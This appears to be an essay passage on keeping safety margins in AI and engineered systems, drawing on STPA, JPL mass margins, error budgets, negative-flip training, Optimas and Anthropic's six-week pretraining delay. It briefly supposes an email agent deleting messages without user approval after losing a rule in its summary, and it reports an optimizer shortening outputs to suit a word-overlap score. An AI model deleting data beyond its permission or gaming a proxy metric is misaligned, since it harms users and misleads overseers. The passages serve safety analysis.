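Tests and logs cover only what exists and what someone thinks to try. Hazard analysis starts from the accidents that people want to prevent and works back to what has to be true for the system to avoid them. Leveson's method, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), has four steps, which an email agent can illustrate:

1. Name the losses and the hazards that lead to them. The user could lose important emails, and the hazard is that the agent deletes some without approval.
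2. Draw the control structure, which shows who directs what and what information comes back. The user instructs the agent, the agent acts on the mailbox, and after compaction it sees the instructions only through a summary.
3. List the control actions that would be unsafe. One is a deletion when the user hasn't approved it.
4. Work out how each could happen. The summary might leave out the rule, or the agent might mistake "keep going" for approval.

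The last step is to write down the previously unstated requirement that every summary contain the user's standing instructions. Someone can then check each summary against it after compaction. STPA can find the problem even when no part has failed, because it looks at unsafe interactions between working parts as well as at failures.

Leveson proposes basing warning signs on these assumptions, and takes some of the terms from assumption-based planning, a method that RAND, an American research organization, developed for long-range planning in the US Army. A planner lists a plan's assumptions, then picks out those that are both important and vulnerable to change (Dewar, Builder and colleagues, 1993, *Assumption-Based Planning*). For each of these, the planner defines a signpost, which is an event or threshold that shows the assumption is weakening, and plans actions to support the assumption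 and prepare for its failure. For the reporting service, the assumption would be that the database can take 300 extra queries a second, and one signpost would be any plan to change the database's machine. Flight Safety Foundation (2018) gives an example from flying, in which designers assume that a pilot will notice low airspeed, and a stall warning indicates that this may not be happening.

Leveson asks whether an assumption could plausibly fail during the system's lifetime, and avoids estimating how likely this is. Such estimates have a poor record. Boeing assumed that its 787's lithium-ion batteries would have a particular type of failure once in 10 million flight hours, but it happened twice in the first 52,000 hours. The drawback of Leveson's approach is that a great many assumptions could plausibly fail, and someone still has to decide which are worth checking often.

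A signpost could have revealed the danger that led to the 2014 explosion at Shell's Moerdijk chemical plant in the Netherlands. *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (Leveson, 2026) reports that tests had originally shown the reactor's catalyst to be safe with ethylbenzene, the liquid operators used to warm the reactor. The catalyst's composition changed over the years, but nobody repeated the tests. During a restart, the catalyst reacted with the ethylbenzene and the reactor exploded, even though the plant's safety devices worked as designed. A rule requiring a new test whenever the catalyst changed would have addressed this risk, but someone would have had to write down that the catalyst's harmlessness was an assumption.

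There is little hard evidence on how well these methods work. Leveson knows of very few scientific comparisons between STPA and HAZOP, the method commonly used in chemical plants, and she isn't a neutral judge because she invented STPA. In the comparison she considers most useful, an experienced HAZOP team recommended 436 actions for part of a fertilizer plant, but none addressed a valve that had to close when another unit shut down. This flaw later contributed to a hydrogen fire.

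Dewar and colleagues admitted that nothing done in the short term can prove a planning method works. Dewar's later book, *Assumption-Based Planning*, reports that using the method typically reveals at least one or two important unstated assumptions. In late 2000, for example, his team pointed out to a manufacturer that its plans assumed continued economic growth. The head of planning was taken aback but agreed to consider a downturn, and the market fell before the company had finished. These examples come from the method's own developer, and it is hard to count the surprises that the method prevented.

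### Margins that shrink together

Removing one safeguard at a time can give the wrong answer when two safeguards protect against the same failure. In the building with two pumps that can each supply all the water, an engineer can switch off the first pump and see no effect, then switch it back on and get the same result with the second. Both tests are correct, but someone who concludes that neither pump is needed may remove both. The same could happen with two lines in a prompt that forbid the same action, or with an email agent that has a rule in its summary and an approval step in its deletion tool.

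Testing combinations of margins takes far more work than testing each margin alone. Twenty margins form 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three, and some need several runs each. A team has to choose which to test, and the best candidates are margins that one event could reduce together. A power cut can make two services restart at once, and a busy week can lengthen an agent's history and leave its reviewer with less time. Two components built on the same base model may also get worse when that model is updated.

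Teams can also avoid the pump mistake by testing in sequence. After permanently removing the first line of a prompt, they should test again whether the second can be removed, because the earlier test of the second line was run with the first still in place. This is difficult when the two margins belong to different teams, since each may have a recent test showing that its own cut was safe.

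## How AI developers can preserve slack

Even after a company finds out that B needs 25 of A's spare servers, A may still cut them, because it pays for them and next year's manager may not know why they are there. The company can write down who needs the slack, put someone outside the team in charge of it, change what the team is scored on, or redesign the system to need less slack.

| Remedy | How it works | Evidence so far | Main cost |
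|---|---|---|---|
| Declare the slack | A release stops if it would break a written need | Accident investigations and worked examples | Keeping the list up to date |
| Give it an owner | Someone outside the team has to agree to a cut | Established practice in spacecraft design | Slower decisions and some unused capacity |
| Put it in the objective | Cutting it lowers the team's own score | Experiments on models and small systems | Extra training and test runs |
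| Need less of it | Less breaks when the slack runs out | Incident reports and engineering practice | Redesign and duplicate parts |

### Contracts that can stop a release

The owners of the reporting service could record, in a file kept with the database's code, that the service needs 300 extra queries a second for ten minutes after a restart. Before each release, a program would add up the recorded needs and compare them with the spare capacity. This check would block the move to the 800-query machine. If a second service had the same need on record, the check would fail even on the old machine, which has 400 queries a second to spare, and the team would learn that it already has too little spare capacity.

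The downstream team can write a test that the upstream machine-learning model has to pass before each release. Software engineers call this a consumer-driven contract. In the driving experiment, the car detector's owners could have required an average disparity error of at most 1.15 beyond 20 metres. This test would have blocked the new disparity model but not the old one.

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) points out that many AI applications depend on another company's model, which may change without notice. A company with such an application has to run these tests on a schedule, for example every night, as well as when its own engineers change something.

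A safety case is a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. It makes a claim, gives evidence and explains why the evidence supports the claim. For a coding agent, the claim might be that dangerous changes rarely reach customers, and the evidence might be a test in which reviewers caught 95% of planted faults. If reviewers had ten minutes per change in that test, the safety case should list that time as a required margin. Lee and colleagues propose linking claims to live measurements. If review time fell to six minutes, the company would know that its evidence no longer applied. They demonstrate their safety case templates on a government system for evaluating tenders, which is a useful illustration but doesn't show whether safety cases reduce accidents.

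Declaring slack takes little effort, but it protects only the needs that someone has noticed. Declarations also become hard to remove once nobody remembers the reason for them. The Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), which builds robotic spacecraft for NASA, links many of its design rules to the lessons behind them. JPL (2025) says in its *Design Principles* that this is partly to keep later edits from unknowingly undoing the fix for an earlier problem.

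### Margins with an owner

Spacecraft usually get heavier as engineers work out the details, and a rocket can lift only so much. JPL's engineers estimate the current mass, add the growth they expect, and compare the total with the limit. Whatever remains is the margin, which they express as a share of the current mass:

margin = (allowed mass − predicted mass) / current mass.

Suppose a spacecraft may weigh 1,000 kg. The current design weighs 800 kg and the engineers expect it to grow by 80 kg, so the margin is 120 kg, or 15%. JPL sets these minimums:

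| Milestone | Mass margin | Power margin |
|---|---|---|
| Mission definition | 23% | 25% |
| Preliminary design review | 12% | 15% |
| Critical design review | 5% | 12% |
| System integration review | 2% | 10% |
| Launch | 0% | 10% |

A margin of 15% is enough at the preliminary design review but too low at the earlier mission definition stage. JPL says the project consumes the margin along a "pre-planned glide slope". The mass margin can end at zero because the finished spacecraft won't get any heavier. Some power margin should remain, however, because the people who fly the spacecraft may need it to deal with surprises. For the same reason, JPL wants 20% of computing resources free at launch, down from 75% when the project chooses its computer.

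A project normally needs a waiver to go below a minimum margin, unless it has a plan to recover the margin by the next milestone. A standard waiver requires approval from nine officials, including JPL's chief engineer. The minimums are binding for some classes of mission and advisory for others.

*Rules for the Design, Development, Verification, and Operation of Flight Systems* (2025), from Goddard Space Flight Center, another NASA centre, assigns the extra margin for surprises to the mission as a whole. Goddard does this because giving every subsystem its own margin would require a larger total reserve. Each team must stay within its allocation and tell the project when it expects to exceed it.

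JPL says its margin figures reflect past experience and don't guarantee that a project will have enough margin. It doesn't compare missions that kept these margins with missions that kept less. The best margin size is therefore uncertain even in a field that has long managed margins carefully, and AI developers have much less experience to draw on. The figures also vary by resource. The Marshall Space Flight Center's policy, reproduced in NASA's software engineering handbook, requires 30% of working memory to be free at launch, but only 10% of one kind of permanent memory.

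An AI company could appoint owners for reviewers' time, spare servers and the space in an agent's context window. But it can't copy the glide slope, because a service that changes every day has no launch after which the design stops growing. The company needs a minimum margin that stays in place while the service runs, more like JPL's power margin at launch.

### Charging for slack

A's calculation gave B's need for servers a shadow price of zero. The company can correct this by charging B rent for the servers it needs. Each of the 25 servers B needs costs A 1 a day and prevents an average loss of 4. If that loss would otherwise come out of B's budget, any rent between 1 and 4 leaves both teams better off. Nobody rents the other 15 servers, so A can safely remove them.

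This works only if B knows what it needs. The company can make B find out by refusing failover traffic from any team without a reservation and then holding a drill.

For a shared queue, the right price rises steeply as the slack runs out. In the simple queue model from earlier, where r is the share of time the server is busy, one more job adds this many service times to everyone else's waits combined:

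r / (1 − r)².

Suppose a reviewer takes ten minutes per change. When the reviewer is busy half the time, an extra change costs other people 20 minutes in total. At 90%, it costs them 15 hours, but the team that sent it notices only its own wait of an hour and a half. If teams had to pay for the delay they caused others, they would have a reason to send fewer changes long before the reviewer was overwhelmed. (The company should charge by the minute, or teams will just send bigger changes.)

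### Error budgets

The downtime that Google's engineers allow Chubby is an example of an error budget. For a service that receives a million requests a month and aims to answer 99.9% of them successfully, the budget is 1,000 failures a month. The team can release new features as fast as it likes while failures stay below that number. Once it uses up the budget, it stops ordinary releases and works on reliability. A team that wants to release features therefore has its own reason to avoid failures.

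An error budget counts failures, though, and slack can disappear long before anything fails. When A cuts to 60 servers, its budget stays full until B next needs the servers A removed, and even then the resulting failure may count against B. To catch the loss earlier, a company can deduct from A's budget whenever a drill shows that A is short of servers.

An error budget can also count a loss of protection as an error. In the inbox experiment, a budget for lost rules would have run down two and a half times as fast as a budget for deletions.

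### Training that penalizes new errors

When a developer updates a model, some answers that used to be right become wrong. In *Positive-Congruent Training*, Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020) call these negative flips and try to reduce them by changing the new model's training objective.

Ordinary training minimizes a loss, a number that is high when the model's answers are poor. Yan and colleagues added a second term that grows as the new model's outputs move away from the old model's. For each training example, they multiplied this term by

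α + β · c,

where c is 1 if the old model got the example right and 0 if it didn't. With β above zero, the new model is pushed hardest to imitate its predecessor where the predecessor was right. It remains freer to differ elsewhere.

They tested this on ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs, using old and new models with the same design. The old model got 30.24% of the images wrong.

| Training method | New model's errors | Negative flips, share of all images |
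|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 30.29% | 6.44% |
| Extra weight on images the old model got right | 29.34% | 5.72% |
| Imitating the old model, mainly where it was right | 30.47% | 2.35% |

With ordinary training, the new model failed on about one in 11 of the images that the old model had got right. The best version of the new method reduced this to about one in 30 and added less than 0.2 percentage points to the overall error rate. On iNaturalist, a set of photographs of plants and animals, negative flips (images the old model got right and the new one got wrong) fell from 7.77% to 2.71%, while the overall error rate rose by 0.7 points. Simply giving more weight to the images the old model got right made both figures worse on iNaturalist.

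Yan and colleagues got an even lower flip rate on ImageNet, 1.70%, by replacing both the old and the new model with groups of models that vote. But this took about 16 times as many parameters, which they consider impractical for large-scale use.

This method suits silent reliance unusually well because the developer doesn't have to know what depends on which answers. It resembles Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's proposal to hold constant everything the objective omits, except that it lets the old model's mistakes change. That is a weakness when another component has adapted to those mistakes. Pinterest's ranking model had adapted to wrong data, so preserving only right answers would not have helped it.

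An updated model can also keep its right answers and still lose some slack, by becoming open to manipulated inputs that its predecessor resisted. *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates*, a 2024 successor, therefore extends the idea to robustness. Researchers are still working on the original problem, for example in *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025).

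### Rewards aligned with the whole system

Ideally, a developer would train all the components together on the result users care about, but this is often impossible. Training adjusts a model by calculating how a tiny change in each weight would affect the result, and nobody can do that calculation through a written prompt, a web search or a choice between two models. Running the whole system thousands of times is also expensive.

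Wu, Sarthi and colleagues (2025), in *Optimas*, instead give each component its own score and train that score to agree with the final result:

1. They run the system as far as one component and have it produce two different outputs for the same input.
2. They complete the run from each output, several times if necessary, to see which leads to better final results on average.
3. They train a scoring model to predict the winner from many such pairs. Its score becomes the component's local reward.
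4. They improve the component on its local reward, using whatever method suits it.
5. They keep the change only if the whole system does better on a small validation set. Then they update the local rewards, because a change in one component alters what the others should produce.

They tried this on five systems built from language models and other tools. Each score is out of 100, and higher is better.

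| Task | Before | Best other method | Optimas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommending products | 21.2 | 21.9 | 24.2 |
| Answering medical questions | 57.5 | 67.9 | 69.1 |
| Searching biomedical data | 40.7 | 41.4 | 50.5 |
| Answering multi-step questions | 33.8 | 44.9 | 50.5 |
| Writing code | 36.7 | 35.7 | 38.9 |

Wu, Sarthi and colleagues report that Optimas improved scores by an average of 11.92% over the best competing method. The average is about 10.6% when Optimas is compared with the best other score in each row of the results table, including the score of the unchanged system. Optimas was the only method that improved all five systems. DSPy, a tool for optimizing prompts, raised the score on multi-step questions by 11 points but lowered the product recommendation score from 21.2 to 18.2.

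When asked to judge which of two component outputs would lead to a better final result, GPT-4o was right 50% of the time, no better than chance. The trained local rewards were right 78% of the time. An output that looks better on its own may be no more useful to the components after it.

Optimas protects only what the final score measures. In one case, that score was based on how many words an answer shared with a reference answer. The local reward came to favour short outputs, and the optimizer then wrote a length limit into the prompt. The limit suited the final score, but Anthropic's experience with Claude Code suggests that the words it removes can turn out to be useful. Optimas would protect B's 25 servers only if the validation set included a failover, and a sample of ordinary days probably wouldn't. It also finds the best setting for each component given the others, which may not be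 the best combination.

### Needing less slack

The reporting service sends 300 extra queries a second for ten minutes after a restart, or 180,000 in all. If it reloaded its data at 50 queries a second, the reload would take an hour but need only 50 spare queries a second. The 800-query machine has 200 a second to spare, so it could handle even two such services restarting together. The database team could keep its saving, but users would have slower reports for an hour a few times a year.

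This is an example of decoupling, or changing two parts so that a problem in one has less effect on the other. Cloudflare could have limited its outage in a similar way by having its machines keep the last working file whenever a new one was too large. The bot detector would then have used a slightly outdated list of features while engineers looked for the fault.

A component should also fail safely when it doesn't get what it needs. Goddard Space Flight Center wants every spacecraft to have a safe mode that keeps it powered and at a safe temperature, uses as little hardware as possible, and doesn't depend on whatever has just failed. JPL requires that, outside critical operations, a spacecraft be able to survive without contact for at least twice the longest planned gap between contacts, so that one missed contact doesn't become an emergency.

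An email agent could follow the same principles. The deletion tool could ask the user directly for approval, so that a bad summary would lead to a refused request instead of a lost email. It could also keep deleted messages for 30 days. Choosing a safe state is harder for some systems. Waymo's cars stopped while waiting for advice, which is sensible for one car but blocked the road when many did it at once.

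Models that learn from one another's outputs are difficult to decouple. A downstream team can keep using the old version of an upstream model while it tests the new one, but somebody then has to run both, and the supplier may eventually withdraw the old one. Buffers between components can also hide faults that would otherwise be fixed, as they did in lean factories. Still, unlike the other remedies, decoupling makes the slack less necessary and a later cut to it less dangerous.

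### Spending and hoarding

Publishing the amount of slack can make it disappear faster. If a dashboard shows 40 idle servers, somebody will ask for them. The company can reduce this temptation by showing 25 as reserved and only 15 as free. Requiring signatures for cuts also helps, but officials may approve a long series of small ones, as Alaska Airlines' regulator did. Reviewers should therefore see the original margin as well as the current one.

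Teams that expect cuts may hide their slack, as hospital units did with empty beds. In a spacecraft project, a team could hide margin by exaggerating how much its part will grow. A central reserve reduces the need to hoard, but only if teams trust that they will get help from it when they are in trouble.

Rent discourages hoarding more directly. If B needs 25 servers but reserves 40, it pays for the extra 15. Where shortages are common, a company can instead set reserves from usage records, as Google's Autopilot does. If shortages are rare, the company probably needs both rent and drills, because B may otherwise save money by reserving too little.

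### Slower improvement

Every contract makes some improvements harder. A test for long-range accuracy would have blocked the new disparity model, even though it was better at short range. If a thousand teams can add tests to a popular model, its owners may be unable to change anything.

Unwritten needs also discourage updates. According to Yan and colleagues, companies already update their models only occasionally, despite a steady stream of better ones, because any new error might break something downstream. With a written contract, the owners can at least change whatever it doesn't mention. They can keep the list of needs short by giving each entry an expiry date and asking its author to renew it. When an improvement matters more than a need it conflicts with, the two teams can agree on a date for the change and retrain the downstream model first.

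### Competition and Anthropic's six weeks

A company that holds more slack than its rivals has higher costs or slower releases, and may lose customers before its caution brings any benefit. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that each company is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of controlling the pace of AI development.

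Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the industry needs to slow down enough to develop AI safely. In a passage reproduced in StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), he announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. (Pretraining is the long first stage, in which a model learns from a huge amount of data.) The main purpose was to improve the security of the model's weights and the quality of its alignment. He said no incident had prompted the delay.

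Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it in research to make future models more capable. This experiment is a shorter version of the 60-to-90-day wait that Amodei proposes as an initial legal requirement for all frontier developers.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, used its model of AI progress to estimate the effects of a six-week delay in Anthropic's pretraining. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though he thinks this is slightly too low. The rest of Anthropic's research continues during the delay, so pretraining behaves like a task with more than five weeks of float, which is the time a task can slip without delaying the whole project.

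The waiting period has a larger effect because it applies to every new frontier model.

| Waiting period | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days | about 2 months | about 3.5 to 5 months |

These are medians with wide uncertainty, and they assume the rule stays in force throughout the period of rapid progress. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, calculated that a 14-day wait would postpone superintelligence by 37 days. They explain that the delay is this short because researchers can keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. They also used the AI Futures Project's forecasting model, so their result isn't independent support for Lifland's. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies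 how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers 14 days hopelessly inadequate.

The estimate of two to three days measures how much later dangerous capabilities arrive, not how much the security and alignment staff can do in six weeks. If they finish protections that would otherwise have had to wait until after training, the delay may be worthwhile even though it hardly changes when those capabilities arrive. Anthropic may also have lost less of its lead than Amodei implies when he calls six weeks "very substantial" in such a close race.

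Investors didn't obviously punish the company either. *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026) cites a Reuters report that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the news, though one morning's price is weak evidence. Amodei argues careful companies also hire more easily, which leads others to copy them. But Anthropic has adopted less than a quarter of the minimum wait it wants the law to require of everyone, which is roughly what the competition objection predicts. A legal minimum would remove the competitive disadvantage among American companies. Lifland thinks making the risks very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the US lead over China, and would therefore probably require an international agreement.
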